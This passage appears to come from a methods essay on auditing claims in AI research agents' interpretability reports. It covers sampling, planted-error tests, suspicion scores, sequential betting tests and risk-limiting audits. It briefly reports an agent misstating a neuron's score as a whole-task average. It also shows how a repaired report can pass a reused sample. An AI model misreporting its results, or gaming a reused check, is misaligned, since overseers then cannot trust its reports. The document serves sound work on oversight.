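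*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) finds that seven of the heads that respond to an ablation were already counteracting the main heads in the undamaged model, and that this opposition weakens when the main heads are removed. This disputes the usual explanation that spare heads compensate for the loss. Suppose head H adds three points to the score for the right answer and another head normally takes one away in response. If switching off H removes both effects, the score falls by two points, although H contributed three. The measured effect also depends on whether the checker sets H's output to zero or to its average, because these change the input to later heads by different amounts.

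Under either explanation, if the model still answers correctly without head H, the re-test correctly flags the claim that the model needs H, but flagging the claim that H normally carries the state would be a false alarm. Re-testing one head at a time can also wrongly confirm that head K plays no part when K is a backup. Checking that kind of claim requires switching off K together with the main heads.

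### Two checkers on the same thirty projects

Bai and colleagues compared their automated evaluator, MechEvalAgent, with human experts on 30 projects, which gives some idea of how much each misses. MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code. Agents did 20 of the projects, ten repeating published research and ten exploring open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm. People did the other ten.

MechEvalAgent tested coherence by checking whether the conclusions matched the recorded results and whether the code followed the plan. It tested reproducibility by running the code and having a fresh session of the same model repeat the work without seeing the report, normally allowing results to differ by up to 5%. It tested generalizability by looking for at least one new model or example on which the finding held. Bai and colleagues ran the evaluation three times per project and counted an item as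 a failure if any run failed it. One human expert judged each project with the same checklist.

The experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these, or 77%, and 51 others. A method that ecologists use to count animals gives a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. If the two searched independently, MechEvalAgent should also have found about 77% of the failures that the experts missed. The 51 others would then be 77% of about 66, which leaves about 15 failures that both missed.

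| | Experts found | Experts missed |
|---|---|---|
| MechEvalAgent found | 67 | 51 |
| MechEvalAgent missed | 20 | About 15 (estimated) |

The estimated total is 153 failures, of which MechEvalAgent found 77% and the experts 57%.

The estimate requires all 138 recorded failures to be real, and some may not be. MechEvalAgent often marked repeated code as redundant when the experts did not, and counting a failure if any of three runs reported it increases false alarms. If only 26 of MechEvalAgent's 51 extra findings were real, the experts' share would rise to 72%. The estimate also requires the experts and MechEvalAgent to find failures independently, which is doubtful. Obvious failures are easy for both to find, which increases the overlap and makes both look more sensitive than they are.

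The published counts are also hard to reconcile. The per-project averages in Bai and colleagues' appendix add up to about 137 issues found only by MechEvalAgent, instead of 51.

Even if the 77% figure is correct, it doesn't measure how often a re-test catches false claims, because many of the failures were missing error bars or code that wouldn't run. But the examples show why it helps to use both kinds of checker. MechEvalAgent found that switching off a supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as switching off random components. A human expert found that an agent had reported a neuron's score of +0.13 as an average over the whole task when it came from translation alone.

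### Planting known errors

A more direct way to measure sensitivity is to plant errors and count how many the checker finds. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues did this in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) with an AI research system that keeps a detailed record of its work. They took 50 claims from its report on classifying stars and corrupted 25, for example by changing a number, inflating an effect or removing a caveat. They repeated this with five different selections of claims and asked an auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol to find the corrupted ones.

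The auditor had an F1 score of 0.965 with access to the research record and 0.268 with only the report. F1 combines the share of corrupted claims it caught with the share of its flags that were correct. The lower score supports the earlier evidence that reading a report is a poor way to check its claims.

The high score partly reflects the large number of planted errors. An auditor that catches 96.5% of false claims and wrongly flags 3.5% of true ones would score 0.965 when half the claims are false, and 96.5% of its flags would be correct. If only 5% of the claims were false, about 59% of its flags would be correct. A checker should therefore record sensitivity and the false-alarm rate separately.

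Queen and colleagues also planted 36 errors in an AI-written paper about proteins and gave eight researchers an hour each to find them. Four had the paper and its code but could not use AI tools, and they found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the research record and an AI auditor to question, and they found an average of 3.5 each, about 10% of the total. These figures are a poor guide to the sensitivity of a re-test, because the researchers had an hour to review a whole paper rather than a single claim.

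Someone other than the checker could take 40 well-established claims about well-understood circuits and make them false by naming the wrong head, reversing an effect or widening the scope. The checker would then re-test them mixed in with the real sample, without knowing which claims had been altered. Unaltered claims from the same circuits would show how often the re-test rejects a true claim.

If the checker catches 28 of the 40, the estimated sensitivity is 70%, but it could plausibly be as low as 53%. If the 5% risk is split equally between this estimate and the sample, the checker of a very long report needs 137 clean re-tests to bound the error rate at 5%, instead of the 85 needed if the sensitivity were known to be 70%. If the checker catches 38 of the 40, only 87 clean re-tests are needed, so improving a weak re-test can save more work than it takes.

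Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In Queen and colleagues' studies, the original record still contained the correct information, so an auditor could find a corrupted claim by checking it against the record. When an agent makes an honest mistake in an experiment, the record supports the false claim. Queen and colleagues therefore say they measured the detection of errors in the record, not scientific correctness.

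The choice of errors matters too. For the human study, Queen and colleagues removed planted errors that looked easy or would have been almost impossible to find in the time allowed, so the result depends on what they counted as too easy or too hard. A checker can also use natural errors by re-testing the wrong descriptions that agents gave of Khan and colleagues' small networks, where the programs provide the right answers.

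### Re-tests that repeat the agent's mistake

Re-running the agent's own code can reveal that the report gives the wrong number, but it will reproduce any mistake in the code. For example, a script with the layer-numbering bug will switch off the same wrong head again and confirm the claim. Even a match to three decimal places shows only that the code gives the same result when run twice.

Reusing the report's code in a re-test can greatly reduce sensitivity without the checker noticing. Suppose the example report has 15 false claims, ten of them caused by a faulty script. A re-test that reuses the script catches none of those ten and 90% of the other five, so its sensitivity is 30%. Planted errors that only change the wording of claims won't reveal the problem, because the checker will catch about 90% of them. Someone would have to plant a bug in the code as well.

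Feature labels can pass on mistakes in the same way. The feature labelled "Texas" responds to the whole southern United States, but a checker who steers it on questions about Texas will still get the result the label predicts. A question about Louisiana would expose the error. Reusing the agent's prompts or ablation baseline carries a similar risk.

The safest re-test starts from the wording of the claim and the verdict rule. The checker writes new code, chooses new prompts and, for a claim about a feature, first tests what activates it. In the earlier case where a rerun gave 0.72 instead of 0.66, MechEvalAgent found the discrepancy because it followed the written instructions rather than running the agent's code unchanged, which would have given 0.66 again.

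The person or model doing the re-test should be independent too. Gan and Gan cite research showing that people, even experts, tend to miss problems that an imperfect automated aid doesn't flag and to follow its wrong advice. A checker should therefore reach a verdict before looking at the agent's result. If a second agent does the re-test, it is less likely to share the first agent's habits if it is built on a different language model. Queen and colleagues used GPT models to find errors that Claude models had inserted, while MechEvalAgent's replications used the same model in a new session.

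New code can contain new bugs, so an independent re-test may raise more false alarms. When its result disagrees with the report, the checker should run both versions on the same prompts and trace where they diverge. If the re-test is wrong, the checker should fix it and rerun it on every sampled claim tested with that code, including those that passed. Rerunning only the failed claims would remove false alarms but leave any missed errors among the claims that passed.

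## Can automatic scores or early stopping reduce the number of re-tests?

An independent re-test can take an hour or more, but a program can go through a whole mechanism report in minutes. It might look for claims that no intervention supports, or for numbers that don't match the agent's files. A language model could also estimate the chance that each claim is false. Either method gives every claim a suspicion score, which is meant to be higher for claims more likely to be false. With these scores, a checker can estimate the error rate more precisely from the same number of re-tests, but the scores help much less with showing that a good report is good.

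Checkers can also save work by using tests that let them stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The fixed plans described earlier don't allow this.

### Re-testing only the most suspicious claims

Suppose a program scores the example report's 300 claims and marks 60 as suspicious. Of these, 24 are false, as are six of the other 240, so the error rate is 10%, though the checker doesn't know this. Re-testing the 60 suspicious claims would find 24 errors, while re-testing 60 claims drawn at random from the whole list would find about six. The score is therefore very useful to someone who wants to repair the report.

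But these 60 re-tests put no useful bound on the error rate, because the checker has learned nothing about the other 240 claims. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that finds the lowest possible error rate by counting every unchecked item as right, and the highest by counting every one as wrong. Here the error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 88%.

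To narrow that range, the checker would have to assume that the score works on this report. The score may have worked well on other reports, but a faulty script can produce ten false claims with tidy logs and matching numbers. A program that looks for missing evidence would rate all ten as safe. Even if all 60 claims rated suspicious passed, the checker couldn't tell whether the report was good or the score had picked the wrong claims.

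### Using a score without trusting it

A checker can use the score in several ways, but the estimate is unbiased only if every claim has a known chance of selection above zero.

One way to use automatic scores is to stratify the sample by score. With 60 re-tests, the checker would draw 12 of the 60 suspicious claims and 48 of the other 240, sampling each group in proportion to its size. This prevents the sample from containing too many or too few suspicious claims by chance.

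The checker can also sample suspicious claims at a higher rate, for example by drawing 30 claims from each group, and correct for this with the Horvitz–Thompson weights described earlier. Each false claim found in the suspicious group then counts as two, and each one found in the other group counts as eight.

A third option leaves the draw alone and corrects the result. Suppose the score is 0.5 for each suspicious claim and 0.05 for each of the others, so the average over all 300 claims is 14%. The checker draws 60 claims from the whole list and happens to get 15 suspicious ones instead of the expected 12. The average score in the sample is therefore 16.25%. If seven of the 60 claims are false, the corrected estimate is

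11.7% − (16.25% − 14%) = 9.4%.

The sample looked slightly worse than the whole report, so the correction lowers the estimate. Choi and colleagues credit this idea, prediction-powered inference, to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023). The method uses a few verified answers to correct an average of many automatic predictions, and the predictions can be badly wrong without biasing the result.

The table compares the methods for 60 re-tests. "Typical error" means the standard error, which measures how far an estimate tends to fall from the true rate over repeated samples. With a worthless score, false claims are equally common in both groups.

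| Method | Typical error, useful score | Typical error, worthless score | False claims not ruled out if all 60 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single draws, score ignored | 3.5 points | 3.5 points | 13 |
| 12 suspicious claims and 48 others | 3.0 points | 3.5 points | 13 |
| Single draws, corrected by score | 3.0 points | 4.0 points | 13 |
| 30 suspicious claims and 30 others | 2.5 points | 4.2 points | 21 |

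Drawing 30 claims from each group gives the best estimate when the score works, as precise as 98 single draws. But it is the worst choice if the score is useless. It also gives the loosest bound if the sample contains no errors, because only 30 re-tests cover the 240 claims that look safe. Proportional stratification improves the estimate less but has neither drawback, so it is a sensible default.

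Subtracting only a multiple of the difference in scores can make the correction safer. Statisticians call a score used this way a control variate. With the best multiple, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between scores and verdicts. The correlation here is 0.5, so the variance falls by a quarter. Halving the number of re-tests would require a correlation of about 0.7. But the checker has to estimate the multiple from the re-tests, and Choi and colleagues cite research showing that this can add considerable uncertainty when the sample is small.

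Automatic scores don't help much when a sample has no errors. If every verdict is "true", the verdicts can't correlate with the score, and the checker has to use the ordinary bound. The example report still needs 54 clean re-tests to bound its error rate at 5%, however good the score is.

Whoever does the re-tests shouldn't see the scores. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI reviewer checked briefs containing nine figures each. When the prompt understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it had the true rate, and it passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Lijo tested only one model, but a person who sees a low suspicion score may also re-test less thoroughly.

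### Scores and verifiers on known answers

Choi and colleagues tested stratification on 8,000 exam questions with known answers. Each language model gave an answer and its confidence in that answer. They grouped the models' answers by confidence and simulated 5,000 audits for each sample size and method, revealing only the sampled answers.

GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. When 200 answers were checked, with each confidence group sampled in proportion to its size, the typical error in estimating that figure was 2.46 percentage points. By the standard formula, a simple random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so proportional sampling needed roughly a fifth fewer checks for the same precision. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.56 points, about what a simple random sample of 75 would give, because the groups differed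 greatly in size and most of the checks went to small ones. Knowing the true spread of errors in every group would have lowered the typical error only from 2.46 to 2.41 points.

They also studied a more ambitious shortcut, in which a second language model, the verifier, judges every answer. People check answers only to measure how often the verifier is wrong, and the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects its verdicts. Eight models each judged the other seven, making 56 pairs. The verifier reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairs, and in none of the 56 on a second test with images.

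An accurate verifier did not necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. A verifier that accepted every GPT-5.5 answer would have been right 80.5% of the time without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where direct checking needed 1.45 times as many labels as using the verifier.

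The next table applies their formula to claims in a very long mechanism report and adds the control-variate method for comparison. Both columns assume unlimited free automatic verdicts and human re-tests that are always right.

| Verifier's sensitivity and false-alarm rate | True error rate | Human re-tests if used only to measure the verifier | Human re-tests if the verifier's verdicts correct a random sample |
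|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 5% | 20% | 105 | 54 |
| 70% and 5% | 5% | 264 | 73 |
| 90% and 5% | 20% | 48 | 33 |
| 90% and 5% | 5% | 144 | 59 |

Each number gives the same precision as 100 single draws without a verifier. A weak verifier doesn't save work if people use their verdicts only to measure its mistakes, especially when errors are rare and false alarms outnumber real errors. The same verifier does save work as a control variate, because the human verdicts then also count as direct evidence about the report. Choi and colleagues' discouraging result therefore applies only to the first use.

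They also calculated the price of a human label above which the verifier's computing cost would be worth paying. In the six favourable pairs, it ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. An hour-long re-test usually costs more than that, so for mechanism reports a verifier's ability to tell true claims from false ones should matter more than its price.

### Selective auditing for a stream of claims

A laboratory that receives reports all year may care less about one report's error rate than about how many errors it misses overall. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this. An expert checks and corrects every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, and checks a small random share of the rest, such as 5%.

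The threshold moves whenever a check finds an error. Suppose the laboratory wants at most 10% of errors to escape. An error found below the threshold lowers the threshold by a tenth of a chosen step. An error found by a 5% spot check of confident answers raises it by 17 steps, because about 19 similar errors have probably escaped for each one found this way. Without the spot checks, the laboratory would not detect errors among the confident answers.

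The method guarantees that the expected number of escaped errors, divided by the expected total number of errors, will be close to the target. It needs no assumptions about the scores or the order of the decisions. The gap is at most

(1 ÷ step size + 1 ÷ spot-check share) ÷ expected number of errors.

With a step of 0.1 and 5% spot checks, the numerator is 30. If the stream contains 3,000 errors, the share of errors that escape is within one percentage point of the target (30/3,000). For a single report with 60 false claims, the gap could be 50 percentage points (30/60), so the guarantee is nearly useless.

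The guarantee also applies to the share of errors that escape checking, which differs from the error rate. If half of an agent's claims are false and 10% of those escape, 5% of all its claims are false and unchecked. Gibbs and colleagues give a second version that directly limits the share of all claims that are false and unchecked. It works even when errors are rare, but for 300 claims and the same settings, its margin is still ten percentage points.

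Tests of the method covered unsafe chatbot answers, interview transcripts and data labels. The share of errors that went undetected was generally close to the target, although two versions slightly exceeded it on a set of jailbreak attempts. All versions required fewer checks than random auditing, which must check 90% of decisions to leave only 10% of errors undetected. The most efficient version often did nearly as well as the best threshold chosen with hindsight. In the interview test, a stronger language model stood in for the expert, and the theory assumes that the expert is always right. If re-tests miss some errors, more will go undetected than the guarantee allows.

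### What happens when a checker extends a failed sample

A checker of a very long report plans 59 re-tests with no errors allowed, but finds one false claim. A plan with one error allowed needs 93 re-tests, so the checker does 34 more and accepts the report if they reveal no other false claims. This second chance to pass raises the risk of wrongly accepting the report above 5%.

If the true error rate is 5%, the first 59 claims are all true with probability 0.95^59, or 4.8%. They include exactly one false claim with probability 15.1%, and the next 34 are then all true with probability 17.5%. The chance of both is 2.6%, which brings the total risk to 7.5%. Allowing another extension, to 124 re-tests with two errors, would raise it to 9.3%.

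The checker can avoid this by planning the extension in advance. For example, they could re-test 70 claims and accept the report if all are true. If exactly one is false, they could re-test another 30 and accept the report if all of those are true. This plan keeps the total risk just under 5%.

### Betting against a bad error rate

Planning every extension is awkward if the checker wants to look at the results after each re-test. Sequential tests allow the checker to look that often. Abraham Wald developed the classic sequential test in the 1940s, and a betting game can explain how it works.

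A checker could start with an imaginary $1 and bet before each re-test that the claim will pass. If exactly 5% of the claims are false, a winning bet at fair odds earns $1 for every $19 staked. A checker who stakes 80% of their money each time gains 4.2% when a claim passes and loses 80% when one fails.

At fair odds, the checker's average wealth stays at $1, whatever the strategy. The chance of ever reaching $20 therefore can't exceed one in 20, since otherwise the average would be above $1 (Ville's inequality). If the true error rate is above 5%, the odds are worse than fair and the chance is smaller still. So a checker who accepts only on reaching $20 has at most a 5% chance of accepting a report whose true error rate is 5% or higher, no matter how often they look or when they stop.

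| False claims found | Total re-tests in a fixed plan | Total re-tests to reach $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |
| 3 | 153 | 193 |

The checker must pick one row before starting a fixed plan, but with the bet they can start at the top of the last column and move down a row after each error. If every re-test is clean, the bet takes 14 more re-tests than the fixed plan. A checker who stakes everything reaches $20 after 59 clean re-tests, the same number as in the fixed plan, but one false claim leaves them with nothing.

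Wald's test uses the ratio of the results' probability at a 1% error rate to their probability at a 5% error rate. Each true claim multiplies this ratio by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or 1.042, and each false claim multiplies it by 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2. The betting game uses the same multipliers, so the ratio equals the checker's wealth. Wald also set a lower limit at which the checker rejects the report. If that limit is ten cents, the checker will reject a report with a 1% error rate at most 10% of the time. Two false claims in the first 24 re-tests would be enough to reach this limit.

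The checker should choose the stake based on the error rate they expect in the report. Without the lower limit, the checker needs about 122 re-tests on average to reach $20 if the error rate is 1%, and more than 360 if it is 2%. Above about 2.5%, the checker's wealth tends to shrink, so the bet usually fails even when the error rate is tolerable.

To get a bound instead of a yes or no, the checker can play a separate game against every possible error rate. The checker rules out any rate whose game has reached $20, and the remaining rates form an interval. The intervals from successive re-tests make up a confidence sequence. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) explains that all the intervals in a 95% confidence sequence contain the true value with at least 95% probability, while an ordinary interval has this guarantee only for one sample size fixed beforehand. After 60 clean re-tests,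 games with an 80% stake give an upper bound of 6.0%, compared with 4.9% from the usual method.

A short list reduces the number of re-tests here too. The example report needs 65 clean re-tests with this bet and 54 under the fixed plan.

### From elections to weighted claims

Election officials use sequential tests in risk-limiting audits, which check an announced result against paper ballots. In a two-candidate example from Waudby-Smith and colleagues, a ballot for Alice counts as 1, one for Bob as 0, and an invalid one as a half, so Alice won if the average is above a half. Auditors draw ballots at random and confirm her win once the whole confidence interval for the average lies above a half. If that never happens, they count every ballot. With a 5% risk limit, the audit has at most a 5% chance of confirming a wrong result. Officials can switch to a full count at any point without raising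 this risk.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* extends the method to ledger entries, which differ in value and may be partly wrong. The steps for a mechanism report would be as follows.

1. The checker gives each claim its share of the total weight, and chooses a risk and a width for the final interval, such as 5% each.
2. They draw one of the untested claims, with probability proportional to its weight. In the example report, a headline claim starts with a 4% chance and a light one with about 0.2%.
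3. They re-test the claim and record the fraction f of it that is wrong. Then they calculate Z, which is f times the claim's weight divided by its chance of selection. On average, Z equals the false weight still on the list.
4. For every possible weighted error rate m, they update the wealth in a separate game:

   new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (Z − μ)).

Here μ is the false weight that would remain if m were right, and λ is the size and direction of the bet, fixed before the draw.
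5. They rule out every m whose wealth has reached $20, as well as rates below the false weight already found or above that weight plus everything untested.
6. They stop when the interval is no wider than the chosen width.

After a checker draws a headline claim and finds it true, 960 points remain. If 50 of those were false, the next draw would pick a false one with probability 5.2%, and the odds in that game change to match. A checker can also draw small batches, which helps when several re-tests share a set-up. Someone who only wants to accept or reject the report can stop and accept it as soon as the whole interval lies below the tolerable rate, as in an election audit.

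Certainty requires many re-tests. A checker of the example report would have to test all ten headline claims and 266 of the light ones to leave less than 5% of the weight untested.

### Scores of unknown quality

The financial method was designed for use with AI tools that score ledger entries but may not work well on a new company's records. In theory, each entry's chance of selection should be proportional to the false weight in it. Auditors don't know that weight in advance, but they can use the entry's weight times its score instead if they know how far off the scores can be. Without that guarantee, this is risky because an entry with a very low score would almost never be drawn, and if it were drawn and found to be false, it would have to represent a great many others. The auditor would need to keep every bet tiny in case that happened.

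When the quality of the scores is unknown, the method draws entries by weight alone and uses the scores as a control variate. After each draw, it compares the entry's score with the average expected for that draw and adds a multiple of the difference to Z. The multiple starts at zero, depends only on earlier draws, and stays small unless scores and errors have been correlated so far. The interval is valid whether or not they are correlated.

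In simulations with 200 entries, sampling by weight gave narrower intervals than sampling every entry with equal probability, especially when a few entries held most of the value. Auditors who sampled with equal probability and didn't use the logical limits in step 5 had to check all 200 entries to reach the 5% width. With weighted sampling, they could stop considerably earlier. Adding scores that closely tracked the errors reduced the number of checks further, but the reduction shrank as the scores became noisier.

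A test on house sales in King County, Washington, had a similar result. It used real prices with invented errors, and two sets of scores whose correlations with those errors were about 0.71 and 0.82. Weighted draws clearly did better than equal ones, and the scores with the higher correlation saved more draws.

These savings may not carry over to mechanism reports. Every entry in the 200-entry simulations was at least slightly wrong, so a checker could compare the scores with actual errors from the start. In a good mechanism report, most claims are entirely true, so a checker may finish the sample before seeing enough errors to tell whether the score works.

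### What to do when a re-test finds an error

Auditors have to find out why each error happened. Under the British standard from the FRC, when several errors share a feature, such as a location or time period, auditors may identify and test every item with that feature. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors consider whether an error came from misunderstood instructions, carelessness or fraud, and fraud is a reason to look more widely.

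Suppose one claim in a random sample of 60 from the example report is false, and the checker traces it to a script that switches off heads in the wrong layer. The checker should then re-test the other nine claims that used the script. If eight of those nine are also false, the checker knows of nine false claims.

The ordinary bound is still based on one error in 60, because the checker found the other eight by tracing the cause of the first, not by random sampling. It allows up to 21 false claims in the whole report. If the checker corrects the nine known ones and changes nothing else, at most 12 remain, or 4% of the list. If the checker corrected only the sampled claim, up to 20 could remain.

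Setting the faulty group aside and treating the rest of the sample as clean would be a mistake. If each of the 30 groups contained two false claims, an error rate of 20%, a sample of 54 would typically include errors from about ten groups. If the checker repaired and excluded those groups, every sampled claim in the other 20 would be true, but only because every group with a failure had been removed. The error rate in those 20 groups would still be 20%.

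This is why the rule described earlier so rarely lets auditors dismiss an error as an anomaly. The Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, words the rule the same way as the British standard. Under the British standard, auditors may leave out a proven anomaly when they project sampled errors to the whole population, but they must still add it to the total if nobody corrects it.

The checker then has to decide whether to extend the sample, ask for repairs or reject the report. Extending makes sense if the plan allows it and the checker can still do enough re-tests to accept the report. After one error, the bet described above needs 40 more re-tests than it would with no errors. After three, it needs 193 in all, so a checker with time for only 100 should stop. Repair is the better choice when the errors share a cause that someone can fix. If they have several unrelated causes, the agent's way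 of working is probably at fault, and correcting individual claims won't help much. The PCAOB also tells auditors to revisit their planning assumptions when errors are more common than expected, along with any other tests they planned using those assumptions. Similarly, someone who had planned light checks of the same agent's other reports should reconsider those plans.

### Why a repaired report needs a fresh sample

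A sample gives information only about the list of claims it was drawn from, so subtracting corrected claims from the old bound works only if nothing else has changed. After an agent fixes a script, reruns its experiments and rewrites its conclusions, claims that were true may now be false, and the report may contain new claims.

Re-testing the original sample doesn't solve this. Suppose the example report has 34 false claims and a sample of 60 contains three of them. The agent corrects those three and resubmits the report. All 60 now pass, which would seem to put the error rate below 5%, but 31 false claims remain. This can happen even if the agent is honest, because it has been told exactly which claims to fix.

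The checker should therefore make a new claim list and draw a new random sample. They should also re-test the repaired claims separately, since they didn't pick those at random.

Repeated submissions create the same problem as repeated extensions. If an agent keeps resubmitting a report whose error rate stays at 5%, and each fresh check has a 5% chance of passing it, the report has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five checks. A checker can keep the total risk at 5% by allowing a 2.5% risk for the first submission, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous risk for each one after that. For a very long report and a tolerable error rate of 5%, this requires 72 re-tests with no errors on the first submission, 86 on the second and 99 on the third.

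## What does a passed check say about the report as a whole?

Suppose a checker draws 54 claims at random from the example report, re-tests them without mistakes and finds them all true. This result supports the conclusion that the report's error rate is below 5%, at the usual 5% risk. It does not show that the report contains no false claims or that its main conclusion is true.

A clean sample is weak evidence that the report is flawless, because 246 of the 300 claims remain untested. A report with a single false claim would pass 82% of the time. The sample is also weak evidence for the main conclusion, since the report could still contain 14 false claims, and the conclusion may depend on some of them. Even if all 300 claims are true, the conclusion can be false because of something the agent left out. The conclusion can also be true when a few claims about details are false.

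### Conclusions that depend on several claims

Suppose the report concludes that switching off head H stops the model from naming state capitals, and that this conclusion needs ten claims to be true. If each has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, all ten are true with probability

0.95^10 = 0.60.

If an argument has ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of being true, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is false. For a 95% chance that all ten are true, each step would need about a 99.5% chance.

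The 95% is an assumption about these ten claims. A reader who knows the error rate is 5% can apply it to a particular claim only if they have no reason to think that claim is more or less likely to be wrong than the rest.

The probability that all ten claims are true also depends on how their errors are related. It is 0.95 if the claims share a script and are always true or false together. It falls to 0.50 if no two are ever false together, because their 5% chances of error then add up to 50%. Every other pattern of errors gives a probability in between.

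An agent can make a conclusion more reliable by supporting it in more than one way. Suppose five of the claims describe patching experiments on H, the other five describe steering the features that H activates, and either set is enough to support the conclusion. Each set is entirely true with probability 0.95^5, or 0.77. Both sets contain an error with probability 0.23 × 0.23, or 0.05, so at least one is entirely true with probability 0.95.

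| What the conclusion needs | Chance that enough claims are true |
|---|---|
| All ten claims | 60% |
| Any nine of the ten | 91% |
| Any eight of the ten | 99% |
| Either of two separate sets of five | 95% |
| Either of two sets of five that share one claim | 92% |

Two sets that share a claim, such as one about what a feature means, can both fail because of one mistake. The risk would be greater if they shared a script.

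A reader who cares about one conclusion should re-test the claims it depends on. If there are ten such claims and all pass a re-test with a sensitivity of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probability that all ten are true rises from 0.60 to 0.85. With a sensitivity of 90%, it rises to 0.95. This takes ten re-tests, whereas a random sample of 54 claims might miss some of the ten.

### The predictive value of a pass

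A reader may also want to know how likely a report that passed is to be good. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calls this probability the predictive value of a pass. In its model, a good report has no false claims and a bad one has f false claims out of n. The checker draws b claims at random and passes the report if all of them are true.

Let p be the probability, before the check, that the report is good. A good report always passes, so the chance that a report is good and passes is p. A bad report passes with some probability q, so the chance that a report is bad and passes is (1 − p) × q. Bayes' rule divides the chance of a good report that passes by the chance of any report that passes:

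predictive value = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q).

The product of fractions that gave the sample sizes also gives q. If two of ten claims are false and the checker draws five, q is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6, or 0.22. Out of 1,000 good reports and 1,000 bad ones, all the good ones and about 222 of the bad ones pass, so the probability that a report that passed is good is 1,000/1,222, or 0.82.

If the report grows to 80 claims but still has two false ones, five draws will miss both in about 878 of the 1,000 bad reports. The predictive value of a pass then falls to 1,000/1,878, or 0.53. Half the reports were good to begin with, so the reader has learned almost nothing from the pass.

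Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on artificial reports assembled from two public collections, FEVEROUS and FEVER, which label each claim by whether the evidence supports it. For each combination of settings, they built 1,000 good reports and 1,000 bad ones and simulated 20 checks of each report. When five claims were checked and each bad report contained two false claims from FEVEROUS, lengthening the reports from 10 to 80 claims raised the pass rate of bad reports from 0.220 to 0.880 and lowered the predictive value from 0.820 to 0.532. The results for FEVER were nearly identical. Checking more claims helped only moderately. For reports of 80 claims, with five false claims in each bad report, checking ten claims instead of three raised the predictive value from 0.550 to 0.667.

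These experiments confirm little beyond the arithmetic. They treated the labels as error-free verdicts and used a computer to make the draws at random, so the results had to match the formula apart from chance variation. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they didn't test real AI-written documents or real fact-checkers, and that in real documents some claims may matter more than others and errors may be correlated.

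Both limits matter for a mechanism report. In the model, a report is bad whether its one false claim is a headline or a detail. Correlated errors can make a pass more informative than the model predicts for a report with a single error. Starting from even odds, if a bad report has one false claim in 300, a clean sample of 54 has a predictive value of 0.55. If a faulty script makes ten claims false, the sample misses all ten only 13% of the time, and the predictive value is 0.88.

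Defining a good report as one with no false claims is also too strict for long reports. If every claim had a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others, only about 5% of 300-claim reports would be flawless. A reader might instead call a report good if three of its 300 claims are false and bad if 15 are. The good report passes the 54-claim check 55% of the time and the bad one 4.7% of the time. If good and bad reports are equally likely before the check, the predictive value of a pass is 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.047), or 0.92.

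### Why length matters here but barely affected the sample size

Under Bańka and Chudziak's rule, a reader who would lose four times as much by using a bad report as they would gain by using a good one should accept a report only if the predictive value is at least 4/5. If good and bad reports are equally likely beforehand and a bad report contains two false claims, this takes five re-tests for a list of ten claims, 40 for 80, and 150 for 300. But bounding the error rate at 5% takes 54 re-tests for 300 claims, and at most 59 for a list of any length.

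Both results are right, because Bańka and Chudziak hold the number of false claims constant, while a bound on the error rate holds their share constant. Two false claims are 20% of a list of ten but 2.5% of a list of 80, so each draw from the longer list is less likely to find one. If a fifth of the claims are false at every length, each draw has a one-in-five chance of finding a false one, however long the list is. The table gives exact results for five draws and even odds.

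| Claims in the report | Pass rate of bad reports, two false claims | Predictive value | Pass rate of bad reports, a fifth false | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.82 | 22% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 55% | 0.64 | 28% | 0.78 |
| 40 | 76% | 0.57 | 31% | 0.77 |
| 80 | 88% | 0.53 | 32% | 0.76 |

With a fifth of the claims false, the predictive value never falls below 0.75, however long the report is.

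The right model depends on how the errors arise and what the reader needs. If an agent makes mistakes at a steady rate, longer reports contain more of them, and the bound on the error rate is a useful summary. If one false claim would ruin the reader's plans, the number of false claims matters, and a sample of fixed size becomes less useful as the report grows.

### What the reader believed beforehand

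The predictive value depends on the prior p, which the sample can't supply. A clean sample of 54 is about 21 times as likely from a flawless report as from one with 15 false claims (1 ÷ 0.047), so it multiplies the reader's odds that the report is good by 21. A reader who starts at even odds ends at 21 to 1, or 95%, while one who starts with a 10% chance ends at about 70%. The lower starting point may be more realistic, given how often agents' descriptions of components turned out wrong in the earlier tests.

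Election auditors disagree about whether to use priors. *Bayesian Election Audits in One Page* (Malagon and Rivest, 2018) explains that a risk-limiting audit bounds the worst-case risk of missing a wrong result, while a Bayesian audit bounds an average risk.

A check can have a low average risk of error and still often pass a flawed report. Suppose a reader starts out 90% sure that the example report is flawless, believes that it otherwise has 15 false claims, and will accept it once they are 95% sure it is flawless. The reader needs only 15 clean re-tests, but a report with 15 false claims would pass that check 45% of the time. *Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections* (2019) describes the same problem in close elections, where the true risk can exceed the average and an observer cannot tell.

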